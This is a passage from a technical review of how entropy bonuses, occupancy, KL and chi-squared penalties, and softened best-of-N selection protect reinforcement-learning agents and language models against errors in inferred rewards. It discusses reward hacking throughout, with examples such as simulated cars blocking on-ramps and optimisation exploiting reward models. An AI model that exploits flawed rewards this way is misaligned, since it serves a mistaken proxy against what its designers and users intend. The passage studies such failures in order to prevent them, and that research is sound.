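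Ashlag and colleagues therefore describe policy entropy as protection against a *locally informed* adversary, who responds to the agent's choices within each state. A *globally informed* adversary also responds to where the agent spends its time.

### One limit on all the errors

Gadot and colleagues work out the best defence against a globally informed adversary for a family of coupled limits. They assume that people know how actions lead to next states, so that only the reward is uncertain. Let d(s, a) be the policy's occupancy, and suppose that the errors satisfy

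‖Δ‖ₚ = (Σ |Δ(s, a)|ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ κ

where the sum runs over all states and actions. The radius κ is the total size of the errors, and p determines how that total depends on the individual errors. With p = 1 it is their sum, ignoring signs. With p = 2 it is the square root of the sum of their squares, and as p goes to infinity it becomes the largest single error.

The agent loses Σ d(s, a) Δ(s, a) to the errors. By Hölder's inequality, a standard result about sums of products, this is at most ‖d‖_q κ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The adversary can reach this limit by choosing

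Δ(s, a) = κ (d(s, a)/‖d‖_q)^(q−1)

so the worst-case return is exactly

nominal return − κ‖d‖_q

where the nominal return is what the agent would earn if the inferred reward were correct.

With p = 1, q is infinite and ‖d‖_q is the largest single occupancy, so the adversary puts the whole error on the state and action that the agent uses most. With p = 2, q is also 2, and the adversary makes each error proportional to the occupancy of that state and action. With p infinite, q is 1 and ‖d‖_q is the total occupancy, which is the same for every policy. The adversary then lowers every reward by κ, so maximising the inferred reward is optimal for the agent.

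To compare them, scale the occupancies so that they add up to 1, and suppose that the agent divides its time equally among some number of state-action pairs:

| Limit on errors | Loss with 1 pair | Loss with 10 pairs | Loss with 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | κ | 0.10κ | 0.01κ |
| p = 2 | κ | 0.32κ | 0.10κ |
| p = ∞ | κ | κ | κ |

When p = ∞, each error can be as large as κ whatever the others are. The errors need not be equal, but spreading has no benefit because they can all be large together. This limit is rectangular, meaning that each state and action has its own cap.

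More generally, Gadot and colleagues match each kind of uncertainty to a penalty. If each state-action pair has its own limit, the adversary uses all of it whatever the agent does. The agent then faces an ordinary problem with lower rewards, for which some hard policy is optimal. If each state has one limit covering all its actions, the penalty is

Σ d(s) κₛ ‖π(·|s)‖_q

where d(s) is the occupancy of state s and κₛ is its limit. For finite p above 1, this penalty encourages the agent to spread its probability within each state, much as policy entropy does. Only the coupled limit also gives it a reason to spread its time across states.

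Suppose a shared error makes the inferred reward overrate 100 state-action pairs by 1 each. To cover this error, κ must be 100 for p = 1, 10 for p = 2 and 1 for p = ∞. An agent that divides its time equally among the 100 pairs loses 1, and its penalty is 1 in all three cases. An agent that uses only one pair also loses 1, but its penalty is 100, 10 or 1 respectively. With p = 1 or p = 2, the agent would give up a lot of inferred reward to spread its time over the group, without reducing its loss from the shared error.

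The limit on the errors also treats all the pairs as interchangeable. Gadot and colleagues derive a weighted version in an appendix, which lets a designer allow larger errors where the reward is less reliable. But the weights cannot express that the rewards in two particular states tend to be wrong together.

### Tests of the occupancy penalty

Gadot and colleagues first tested their penalty on small random problems with 5, 10 or 15 states and five actions. They trained one policy against a coupled limit with p = 2 and another against a rectangular limit with the same radius in each state. They scored both on 1,000 rewards drawn from a normal distribution around the training reward, with errors correlated across states and actions. Neither policy was trained using any information about these correlations.

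The coupled policy had the higher average return on the worst 5% of rewards, and its performance depended less on the choice of radius. The lower sensitivity is partly a matter of scale, because at the same radius the rectangular penalty is about 3.9 times the coupled one for a policy that divides its time equally among 15 states. The higher return is better evidence for the coupled penalty, because the researchers tried a range of radii for both methods. However, the comparison used random correlations in tiny problems and didn't include an ordinary entropy bonus.

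They then used two simulated control tasks, with ten random seeds per method. In one, a car had to climb a hill and the reward penalised small accelerations. In the other, a four-legged robot had to walk forward and the reward penalised positions off the centre line but within a strip. After training, the researchers changed the range of penalised accelerations or the width of the strip. Widening the strip from 1 to as much as 4 meant the training reward had overrated every position in the added area, so this test does involve an error that neighbouring states share.

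The occupancy penalty beat standard training when the range differed greatly from the one used in training. It also beat *domain randomisation*, which trains an agent on many variations of a task, even though that method could train on the test variations. However, the penalised agent also did better than the standard agent on the original reward, so some of its advantage may come from easier learning rather than from protection against errors. The standard agent had an entropy coefficient of about 0.004 in the car task and zero in the robot task, so the results don't show how a properly soft policy would have done.

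### State entropy

Ashlag and colleagues take a related approach, which keeps the logarithm from the entropy bonus but applies it to states. *State entropy* measures how evenly the agent divides its time:

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

The agent maximises its expected inferred reward plus α times this quantity. It gets a bonus for random actions only if they change which states it visits.

Their theorem has the same form as the one for policy entropy. Let Δ(s) be the average error of the actions that the policy takes in state s, and let S be the number of states. The adversary's budget is

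α log[(1/S) Σ exp(Δ(s)/α)] ≤ ε

and the lowest expected true reward it can force on the policy is

E[r] + α(H(d) − log S) − ε

The earlier one-state proof also works with states in place of actions. The budget weights every state equally, however often the agent visits it, so the adversary does the most damage by overrating the states the agent visits most. The worst error at state s is α log(S d(s)) + ε.

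With 100 states, α = 1 and ε = 0, suppose the agent divides its time equally among ten states. The inferred reward can be too high by log(100 × 0.1) = 2.30 in each of those ten, so the agent's guarantee is 2.30 below its expected inferred reward. The gap falls to 0.69 if the agent divides its time equally among 50 states, and to zero if it does so among all 100.

The set of possible errors again depends on the policy. Only the average error of the actions the policy takes counts towards the budget, so an action it never takes can have any true reward. State entropy therefore gives the agent no reason to hedge between two actions that lead to the same state, even if the inferred reward may have ranked them wrongly.

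As with policy entropy, raising the temperature helps much less when many states share the same error. If half of all states are overrated by the same amount and the rest are correct, the guarantee covers an error of at most 2ε at any temperature. If only one state in 100 is overrated, that limit rises towards 100ε as the temperature increases.

The route with ten forks shows how differently these regularisers behave. Suppose again that the two routes tie on inferred reward, and that both actions at each fork lead to the same next state:

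| Regulariser | Probability of the branching route |
|---|---|
| Policy entropy | 99.9% |
| KL penalty from a uniform policy | 50% |
| Occupancy penalty with p = 2 | 65% |
| State entropy | 50% |

The occupancy penalty slightly favours the branching route because it counts two state-action pairs at each fork. If the two actions led to different states, the branching route would have 20 states and the plain route 10, so state entropy would also favour the branching route, giving it a probability of 67%. Counting states is still much better than counting paths, because the branching route would have only twice as many states but 1,024 times as many paths.

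### Regions that share an error

State entropy still has the duplication problem, because it counts states without considering which ones share an error. Suppose a floor is divided into 99 squares of carpet and one of tile, the inferred reward is equal everywhere, and all the carpet squares share one error. An agent that maximises state entropy will spend 99% of its time on the carpet. Dividing the tiled area into 99 smaller squares would reduce this to 50%, even though the floor itself would be the same.

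A regulariser built for this problem needs to represent the correlations. In one state, that meant penalising the variance of the policy's average error, and the same penalty works over many steps with occupancies in place of action probabilities:

Σ Σ d(i) d(j) K(i, j)

Here i and j index state-action pairs, and K(i, j) is the covariance of their errors. If carpet and tile have the same inferred reward and independent errors of equal variance, the best policy spends half its time on each, however many squares there are.

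There is also a worst-case version, in which an adversary can choose any errors with ΔᵀK⁻¹Δ ≤ κ², where Δ is now the list of all the errors. The most the agent can lose is κ times the square root of the double sum. When K describes independent errors of variance 1, this is exactly Gadot and colleagues' penalty for p = 2. Their penalty is therefore right for uncorrelated errors but needs a different K for correlated ones.

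If the inferred reward is a weighted sum of features, the agent's average error is the sum of each weight's error times the policy's average value for that feature. This makes the calculation much smaller, because the designer only has to know how uncertain each weight is and how the weights' errors are correlated. Two routes with the same average features have the same total error, even if they share no states. But if the designer has left out a feature, K won't include the errors caused by the omission, as in the one-state case.

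### Obstacles and moved goals

The most common test of robustness over many steps is to put a new obstacle in the agent's way. Eysenbach and Levine did this in the pushing task described earlier. The soft policy had learned many routes and often got the puck around the obstacle.

A navigation task tested whether a soft policy does more than add noise. The agent had to cross an area while avoiding penalised regions near the start. The soft policy acted almost deterministically near those regions and more randomly afterwards, and it often got around a new L-shaped obstacle that always stopped the standard agent. Adding the same amount of noise to every action of the standard agent also got it past the obstacle, but sent it into the penalised regions.

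Ashlag and colleagues compared agents trained with no regulariser, with policy entropy and with state entropy on a similar pushing task. They measured state entropy over the puck's position. They placed three blocks, each 3 centimetres wide, across the direct path to the goal. They trained every method with 25 random seeds and tested each policy in 200 episodes. The agents trained with state entropy were substantially more successful than the others at getting around the blocks.

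They also used a small grid world, where the agent learned to walk from one corner to the opposite one, and made three kinds of changes after training:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A long wall in a random column | State entropy did much better than policy entropy or no regulariser |
| Walls on seven random squares | Both kinds of entropy helped, with policy entropy slightly ahead |
| The goal moved to a random square | Policy entropy helped, and state entropy helped more, especially when the new goal was far away |

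The agents with state entropy also had some policy entropy, because training was unstable without it. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained these agents for another 2 million steps with state entropy alone. Policy entropy fell sharply, but the agents remained about as robust, so policy entropy was probably not responsible for their advantage.

Ashlag and colleagues explain their results by saying that policy entropy usually adds randomness along one main path, which a large obstacle can block. This seems hard to reconcile with Eysenbach and Levine's soft policy, which used many routes. In a deterministic environment, a soft policy takes each complete path with probability proportional to exp(total reward/α), where α is the temperature. It can therefore spread across several routes if their rewards are close enough relative to α, although it favours routes with many small variations.

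The temperature may account for some of the difference. Eysenbach and Levine found robustness only at relatively high temperatures. When they moved the puck partway through an episode, for example, only the policy with the highest temperature coped with large displacements. Ashlag and colleagues used the highest temperature that reduced ordinary performance by less than 5%. That temperature may have been too low for the agents with policy entropy to learn different routes.

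The training algorithms also differ. Eysenbach and Levine used soft actor-critic, which includes future entropy in the value of each action, so the agent gets credit for moving to places where it will have several good options. Ashlag and colleagues used PPO. Standard versions of PPO reward randomness in the states the agent visits but don't count later entropy when judging an earlier action, so an agent trained that way has less reason to keep several routes open.

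The results are compatible because the two papers made different comparisons. Eysenbach and Levine showed that a soft policy could beat a deterministic one, and Ashlag and colleagues showed that state entropy could beat policy entropy. It would be useful to test state entropy against soft actor-critic at a high temperature on the same obstacle.

### What these tests say about reward errors

An obstacle changes how actions affect the world but leaves the reward unchanged, so the reward theorem doesn't explain why state entropy helps with walls. Ashlag and colleagues prove that no penalty based only on the policy and the original dynamics can exactly equal the loss from a set of changed dynamics. Their proof uses the case where every state and action earns the same reward. Changing the dynamics then can't change the return, so the penalty has to be zero for every policy. For changed dynamics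 they instead prove a lower bound on performance, and adding policy entropy weakens that bound.

Some of Eysenbach and Levine's other tests are harder to classify, because they changed the rewarded outcome by moving a physical object, not by making the reward favour the wrong outcome. In one, they moved a button that a robot arm had to press. In another, the arm had to put a peg in a hole, and they searched for the most damaging place to move the hole. Both the soft and the standard policy succeeded almost every time when the hole moved slightly. At 1.5 or 2 centimetres only the soft policy still succeeded, and beyond that both failed.

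The moved goal in the grid world is the clearest test of a reward error. The training reward overrated the old goal square by 1 and underrated the new one by 1, and the dynamics stayed the same. State entropy helped, as the theorem would suggest, because an agent that visits more squares is more likely to find the new goal.

But this kind of error is very favourable, because it affects two squares, every other square is harmless, and the agent only has to reach the right square once. The problem resembles the search for an unknown target, where wrong guesses only waste time. This example doesn't show what happens when the inferred reward overrates a whole region, or when some squares do lasting harm.

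In those cases, visiting more states could make things worse. Suppose 100 squares look equally good, but one that people always avoid has a hidden cost of 50 per step. An agent that spends equal time on every square loses 0.5 per step on average, while an agent that keeps to the squares people use loses nothing. Supporters of trusted behaviour would expect hidden costs to be in the places people avoid. A designer can account for this by replacing state entropy with a penalty for departing from the occupancy of a trusted policy, which is the same change as replacing a uniform reference policy with a trusted one.

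### Estimating where the agent goes

State entropy is also harder to use than policy entropy. An agent can calculate the entropy of its action probabilities directly, but it has to use trial runs, or *rollouts*, to estimate how often it visits each state. Ashlag and colleagues varied the number of rollouts in each estimate while keeping the total at 32 per update. With few rollouts, the advantage over policy entropy shrank. At four, the confidence interval for state entropy included the average for policy entropy, so the difference was no longer clear. This doesn't establish their stronger claim that state entropy could become a disadvantage. Performance on the original task hardly changed, so a designer wouldn't notice the problem without testing the agent on altered tasks.

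They offer two explanations, the first of which is statistical. Their method estimates entropy from the distance between each visited state and its neighbours, and the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/D) for n rollouts in D dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many rollouts, compared with four times for an ordinary average. This can't be the main reason in the pushing task, though, because the puck's position has two dimensions, and for D = 2 the error shrinks at the same rate as for an ordinary average.

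The second explanation fits better. If the agent estimates state entropy from a single rollout, it can get a high estimate by taking the longest possible route and visiting many states on the way. It then learns one long, deterministic path instead of several different ones, so a single obstacle can still stop it every time.

### Errors that cancel along a path

Some errors shared across states do no harm. In potential-based shaping, for example, a penalty for leaving a state cancels the bonus for entering it. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a robust set shouldn't contain many rewards that differ only by shaping, so they group such rewards and keep one from each group.

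Their main theorem shows that this leaves every policy's worst-case return unchanged. The benefit is in the search for the worst reward. When an algorithm estimates from limited data how to make the reward worse, noise can push it towards changes that don't affect the agent. In a grid world with a p = 2 limit, a persistent share of the standard adversary's updates went towards such changes. Removing that share led to policies with a considerably higher worst-case return.

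The theorem requires the shaping to leave each policy's total return exactly the same. Leaving the *ranking* of policies the same isn't enough, as the paper's own introductory example shows. An agent chooses between two actions, each with a true reward anywhere between 0 and 1. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change which action is better, so the paper suggests two ways to choose a representative. One sets the second reward to 0 and the other sets the average to 0. The guarantees are then:

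| Possible rewards | Always the first action | Even split | Always the second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second reward set to 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Average set to 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the original set, every policy has the same guarantee. Under the first rule the agent should always take the second action, and under the second rule it should choose each action with equal probability. This is the same reference-point problem as in *Inverse Reward Design*. The theorem avoids this problem by fixing the potential of the starting state at zero, but the example doesn't meet that condition.

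Liu and colleagues also combined their method with an entropy bonus or a KL penalty on eight control tasks and video games. For each batch of experience, they trained a network to find the shaping component of the reward, subtracted that component and updated the policy as usual. The average return on the original reward rose by 17.6% with the entropy bonus and 39.0% with the KL penalty.

To test the agents with mistaken rewards, they then randomly altered the training reward in the walking and running tasks so that moving backward could also earn reward, and scored the agents on the original reward. With large alterations, a simulated two-legged walker trained with the entropy bonus scored −260 without their method and −188 with it. When they restored the shaping component in stages, the score fell at each stage.

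Training on a faulty reward and scoring on the correct one is the right way to test protection against reward errors. But this comparison doesn't show whether an entropy bonus helps, because all the agents had one. The walker also scored very poorly with either method, given that it could earn around 3,000 when trained on the correct reward.

The improvement can't come from a change in the optimal soft policy either, because shaping doesn't affect which policy is optimal. If training had found the optimal policy in both cases, the scores would have been the same. Removing the shaping component seems to have made the reward easier to learn from, which would also explain the higher returns on the original reward.

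## Does the protection survive errors that are largest where the inferred reward is highest?

A learned reward can be accurate for nearly everything an agent would ordinarily do and still assign enormous, undeserved scores to a few unusual actions. An agent that optimises the reward will favour those actions. This is a more severe form of the optimizer's curse, because the errors can't be treated as ordinary noise of a known size. An entropy bonus or a KL penalty is meant to limit how strongly the agent favours the overrated actions. Whether it protects against the errors depends on how quickly they become rarer as they get larger, and on whether the overrated actions are also bad ones.

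### Large errors for a small penalty

Suppose an agent pays a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy π₀. When the reference policy acts, the inferred reward overrates the action by more than t with probability 1/t². An error above 1,000,000 then turns up once in 10¹² actions. If the agent raises the total probability of such actions to 0.001 and otherwise behaves as before, the KL divergence is

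0.001 log(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 log 0.999 ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02

in *nats*, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The error adds at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 to the inferred reward. The penalty would need a weight α of about 50,000 to make this unattractive. Even then, the agent could do the same with errors above a billion, which would add at least 1,000,000 for 0.03 nats.

An exponential tail doesn't allow this. If errors above t have probability e^(−t), an error above 1,000,000 is so rare that raising its probability to 0.001 takes about 1,000 nats. With 0.02 nats, an agent can raise the average error by at most 0.21.

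Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential, and *light-tailed* otherwise. If the inferred reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an inferred reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. If the true reward is light-tailed, these policies earn almost no more true reward than the reference. (The "catastrophe" in the title is a failure to improve on the reference. The agent does worse than the reference only if the overrated actions are also harmful.)

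The soft policy's probabilities are proportional to π₀(a) exp(r(a)/α). If the inferred reward has a heavy upper tail, the sum of these terms is infinite at every temperature. No policy is then optimal, because the agent can always do better by seeking out a rarer and larger error. A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible outputs, so an optimal policy exists, but Kwa and colleagues point out that the reward can still behave as if it were heavy-tailed over the range that matters.

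They also point out that the low-KL policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training may not find them. Capping the inferred reward rules them out entirely. A cap does little harm where extreme rewards are always errors, but an agent trading shares can make or lose enormous sums, and a capped reward gives it no incentive to take their full size into account.

### Light tails and independence

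Light tails limit how much an agent can raise the error with a given amount of KL, but they don't ensure that its true reward goes up. To guarantee an increase, Kwa and colleagues also assume that an action's error is independent of its true reward, so knowing how good an action is gives no information about how much the inferred reward overrates it.

Write R for the true reward, so that r = R + Δ and exp(r/α) = exp(R/α) exp(Δ/α). Under independence, the second factor doesn't change the relative weight of good and bad actions. The soft policy then earns exactly the true reward it would have earned with no errors at all. If the true reward has no upper limit, the policy's expected true reward also has none as the temperature falls. (The tails must be thinner than exponential for this to work at every temperature. With the tail e^(−t), no policy is optimal once α is 1 or less.)

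This assumption allows errors to be correlated across actions. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are long, and the inferred reward overrates all of them by 3. If long answers are just as good as short ones, the soft policy at α = 1 raises their share from 50% to 95%, which does no harm. But suppose padding makes every long answer worse by 1, so their inferred reward is 2 higher than that of short answers. The soft policy then writes long answers 88% of the time, and its average loss from padding rises from 0.50 to 0.88.

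Weaker assumptions that sound sufficient often aren't. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true rewards follow a standard normal distribution. Actions with a true reward between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and the inferred reward is exactly right for all others. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. But the highest scores go mostly to actions with middling true rewards and large positive errors, so the average true reward levels off as the agent demands higher scores. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but its own figures imply 1. The conclusion is the same.) A soft policy is also affected. At α = 0.5 it gets an average true reward of 0.49, compared with 2 if the errors were independent.

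Kwa and colleagues think that independence fails in practice. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimised language models against learned reward models and found that the true reward eventually fell as the KL divergence grew. Light-tailed, independent errors can't produce that fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the answers with the largest errors also tend to be bad.

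### Tails measured on two reward models

The same paper measured the tails of the scores from two openly available reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous.

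They then searched for high-scoring strings with a method designed to find adversarial inputs. The chat model would hardly ever produce the highest-scoring string they found. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, so the KL penalty easily deters the use of this string.

This is moderately good evidence that catastrophic Goodhart wasn't a danger for these two models. But it concerns the tails of the scores, which are only indirect evidence about the tails of the errors. Random sampling can also miss rare failures. If one answer in a million has an error of 1,000,000, a sample of 16,000 will miss it 98% of the time, and an agent could raise its probability to 0.001 with a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats. The adversarial search makes such a failure less likely but doesn't rule it out, since it covered a tiny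 part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

### Why a chi-squared penalty is stricter

KL divergence averages the logarithm of π(a)/π₀(a), so making an action a billion times as likely costs only 20.7 nats times its new probability. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a)²/π₀(a) − 1

Here is what each divergence comes to when an agent gives errors above 1,000,000 a probability of 0.001, which always adds at least 1,000 to the inferred reward:

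| Probability of an error above t | KL divergence | Square root of chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t² | 0.02 | 1,000 |
| 1/t³ | 0.03 | 1,000,000 |
| e^(−t) | 1,000 | more than 10^200,000 |

The square root is useful because, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from π₀ to π changes the average of any quantity by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under π₀. A small chi-squared divergence therefore prevents a large gain from rare errors if the errors have finite variance, even when they are heavy-tailed. With the 1/t² tail, the variance is infinite, so the inequality gives no limit.

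Laidlaw and colleagues use this inequality to derive a guarantee about the true reward. The guarantee applies to a correlated proxy, meaning one whose correlation ρ with the true reward is positive under the reference policy. As before, ρ measures how well the two rewards agree, not whether different actions share errors. They define *reward hacking* as what happens when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In their traffic example, the controlled cars learned to block the on-ramps, which raised the average speed on the motorway but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

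To derive the guarantee, rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and call them z (inferred) and y (true). The quantity z − ρy then has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ². By the inequality, its average under a new policy is at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). Rearranging gives

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) [inferred gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)]

where each gain is the improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations of that reward, and χ² compares the occupancies of the two policies. With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, an inferred gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, while an inferred gain below 0.6 guarantees no improvement. The guarantee doesn't assume anything about the tails beyond finite variance, or about which actions share errors.

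### One bad action in ten thousand

A small example shows how much this can matter. The reference policy does three things:

| Kind of action | Reference probability | Inferred reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49.995% | 1 | 1 |
| Poor | 49.995% | 0 | 0 |
| Flawed | 0.01% | 20 | −20 |

The reference policy earns 0.50 in true reward, and the correlation between the inferred and true rewards is 0.72. A soft policy relative to this reference at α = 1 takes the flawed action more than 99.99% of the time and earns almost −20. Raising the temperature prevents this loss, but the soft policy never earns more than 0.51 at any temperature, barely above the reference policy. A penalty strong enough to suppress the flawed action also leaves the policy barely favoring good actions over poor ones.

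The policy that maximises the penalised objective of Laidlaw and colleagues takes the flawed action 0.6% of the time and the good action otherwise, which gives a true reward of 0.87. Their bound guarantees an improvement of 0.26, and the actual improvement is 0.37. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 would get a true reward of 0.996. The results are the same whether the flawed action is a single action or a thousand near-copies with the same error and the same total probability.

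The protection can fail because ρ has to be estimated. A sample of 1,000 of the reference policy's actions has a 90% chance of containing no flawed ones. The inferred reward would then appear to agree perfectly with the true one, so the estimate of ρ would be 1. The penalty's weight is proportional to √(1 − ρ²), so it would be zero, and the agent would take the flawed action every time. The theorem also requires ρ to be positive, which limits how harmful the flawed action can be. If its true reward were −1,000, ρ would be negative and the theorem wouldn't apply.

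Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their bound doesn't always allow an improvement over the reference policy. They construct problems where some policy beats the reference on both rewards, but the bound isn't above zero for any policy. An agent that maximises the bound at least avoids reward hacking in these problems, because it can always stay with the reference.

### Tests in five environments

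They tested the penalties in a traffic simulator, a model of pandemic restrictions, an insulin controller for simulated diabetes patients, a language model and a small grid world. In each one, the inferred reward had a positive correlation with the true reward under the reference policy, and optimising it without a penalty led to reward hacking. These are the median true rewards over five training runs, with the best penalty weight for each method:

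| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as on actions | 6.86 |
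| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions | 9.17 |

Using any penalty made by far the largest difference, but the kind of penalty also mattered. In the glucose task, penalties on action probabilities didn't improve on the reference policy, while penalties on occupancy cut the loss by about a third. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the action probabilities, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee a true improvement over many steps.

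The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker. Chi-squared was clearly better in the grid world, but elsewhere the differences were modest, and with the language model the gap of 0.13 was smaller than the spread between KL runs. When the researchers measured occupancy over states alone, KL did slightly better in the pandemic task. They also chose the best weight for each method using the true reward, which a designer can't do in practice. Chi-squared did work well over a wider range of weights, which is a fairer point in its favour.

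For the language model, the "true" reward came from a larger reward model, and the researchers found that enough optimisation could exploit that one too. Researchers usually measure reward hacking in language models against a larger reward model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for example, used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to label 278,496 pairs of summaries, then fitted the inferred reward to those labels. Scoring against the larger model doesn't detect mistakes that it shares with the smaller one, including those that come from human judgments.

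### Errors from limited data

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, reach chi-squared divergence by another route. They study a learner with n human comparisons between answers from the reference policy. The learner's reward estimate will be poor for answers that the reference rarely gives, and a policy that favours those answers will suffer for it. How much it can suffer depends on the *coverage* of the policy,

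C = Σ π(a)²/π₀(a)

which is 1 + χ². If the reward estimate has a mean squared error of ε² under the reference, its average absolute error under π is at most ε√C, again by Cauchy–Schwarz. A chi-squared penalty therefore charges the agent for how far it strays from the data in terms of the error this could cause.

Their algorithm slightly changes *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward. The original method equates reward with the logarithm of π(a)/π₀(a), up to scale and a constant. Theirs uses the ratio plus its logarithm, which corresponds to applying both penalties at once. If rewards range from 0 to 10 and the penalty weight is 1, an action can become up to about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference with the KL penalty alone, but only roughly 11 times as likely with both penalties.

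They prove that with the right penalty weight, the policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is larger when the data cover the comparison policy less well. A learner can therefore compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover others badly. The original method has no such guarantee.

But the proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the learner can represent the right policy exactly. Under those assumptions the error shrinks to zero as data grows, so the result doesn't cover errors caused by an omitted feature or a bias the labellers share. The constant in the bound also contains exp(2R), where R is the largest possible reward. For R = 10 this is about 485 million, so the theorem shows how errors scale but doesn't give a usable limit on them. The best weight also depends on the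 true reward, which is unknown.

Some methods look at features instead of probabilities. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose features are unusual compared with those of the model before reinforcement learning. Let h be an answer's features, δ the errors in the reward model's weights and Σ the covariance of the features in ordinary answers. If δᵀΣδ is at most B, the error for any answer is at most

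√(B hᵀΣ⁻¹h)

An answer five standard deviations longer than usual can thus have five times the error of an answer one standard deviation longer than usual. This handles shared errors directly, because a mistaken weight on a feature affects every answer with that feature. Unlike a chi-squared penalty, it doesn't penalize an answer for being rare if its features are ordinary. It doesn't protect against errors from features that h leaves out.

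More recent theory allows for a reward model that can't represent the true reward, but it needs strong assumptions. In *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove guarantees for KL-regularised learning when the best available reward function is wrong by at most ζ on every action, including those the reference policy almost never takes. They also assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that observation noise is light-tailed and that the learner knows ζ.

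A limit on the error in every action's inferred reward rules out the errors that this section is about. If the inferred reward is never wrong by more than ζ, even a hard policy, which always takes the action with the highest inferred reward, loses at most 2ζ compared with the best policy, so no penalty is needed to prevent a disaster. Unlike an agent with a fixed inferred reward, the learner of Hong and colleagues also observes noisy samples of the true reward as it acts, so it can correct itself.

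### Drawing several answers and choosing one

Many systems optimise a reward without further training. In *best-of-N* sampling, the simpler substitute for a quantilizer mentioned earlier, a language model generates N answers and the system returns the one a reward model scores highest.

More drafts aren't always better. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases where, for a reward model with a given mean squared error, regret grows in proportion to √N, where N is the number of drafts, until it levels off. Regret grows because a larger set of drafts is more likely to include a bad answer with an inflated score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the true reward inevitably rises and then falls for a broad class of such methods, and proposes finding the turning point and stopping there.

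*Soft best-of-N* draws the same N answers, then picks answer a with probability proportional to exp(r(a)/α). When the temperature α is very low, this is ordinary best-of-N, and when α is very high, it samples from the reference. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the method approaches the soft policy relative to the reference as N grows, and that the KL divergence between them shrinks in proportion to 1/N. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, three answers are enough to bring this divergence below 0.1 at α = 1, but the same bound requires about 55,000 answers at α = 0.1.

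With a wrong reward, getting closer to the soft policy may be a bad thing. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse this case and report that softening the choice reduces the harm from optimising a wrong reward, especially when the reward model is poor. They assume that true and inferred rewards are bounded, and measure the reward model's error by

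α log E[exp(Δ²/α)]

where the average E is over the reference policy's answers. At a high temperature this is close to the mean squared error, and as α falls to 0 it rises to the largest squared error for any answer. Softening should therefore help most when the worst error is much larger than the typical one. Their comparison is partly between upper limits on regret, though, and a lower limit doesn't prove that the regret itself is lower.

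For any given set of drafts, soft selection beats hard selection only if the top-scoring draft is worse than the weighted average of all the drafts. The example with the flawed action shows when that happens. The table gives the expected true reward, with a second version where the flawed action has an inferred reward of only 2:

| Drafts | Best-of-N | Soft at α = 1, flawed score of 2 | Soft at α = 1, flawed score of 20 |
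|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | −1.00 | 0.72 | −1.24 |
| 10,000 | −12.27 | 0.72 | −12.37 |

Best-of-N (hard selection) uses only the ranking of the drafts, so the size of a flawed answer's score doesn't affect the choice once that answer ranks first. With eight drafts, a flawed answer seldom appears, and softening the selection only means that good answers are sometimes passed over. With 1,000 or more, softening helps a great deal if the flawed score is only slightly too high relative to the temperature. If the flawed score is 20, soft selection does slightly worse than hard selection, because it also picks the flawed answer whenever there is one and picks good answers less reliably when there isn't. Using fewer drafts works better than softening in all these cases.

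### An entropy bonus in language-model training

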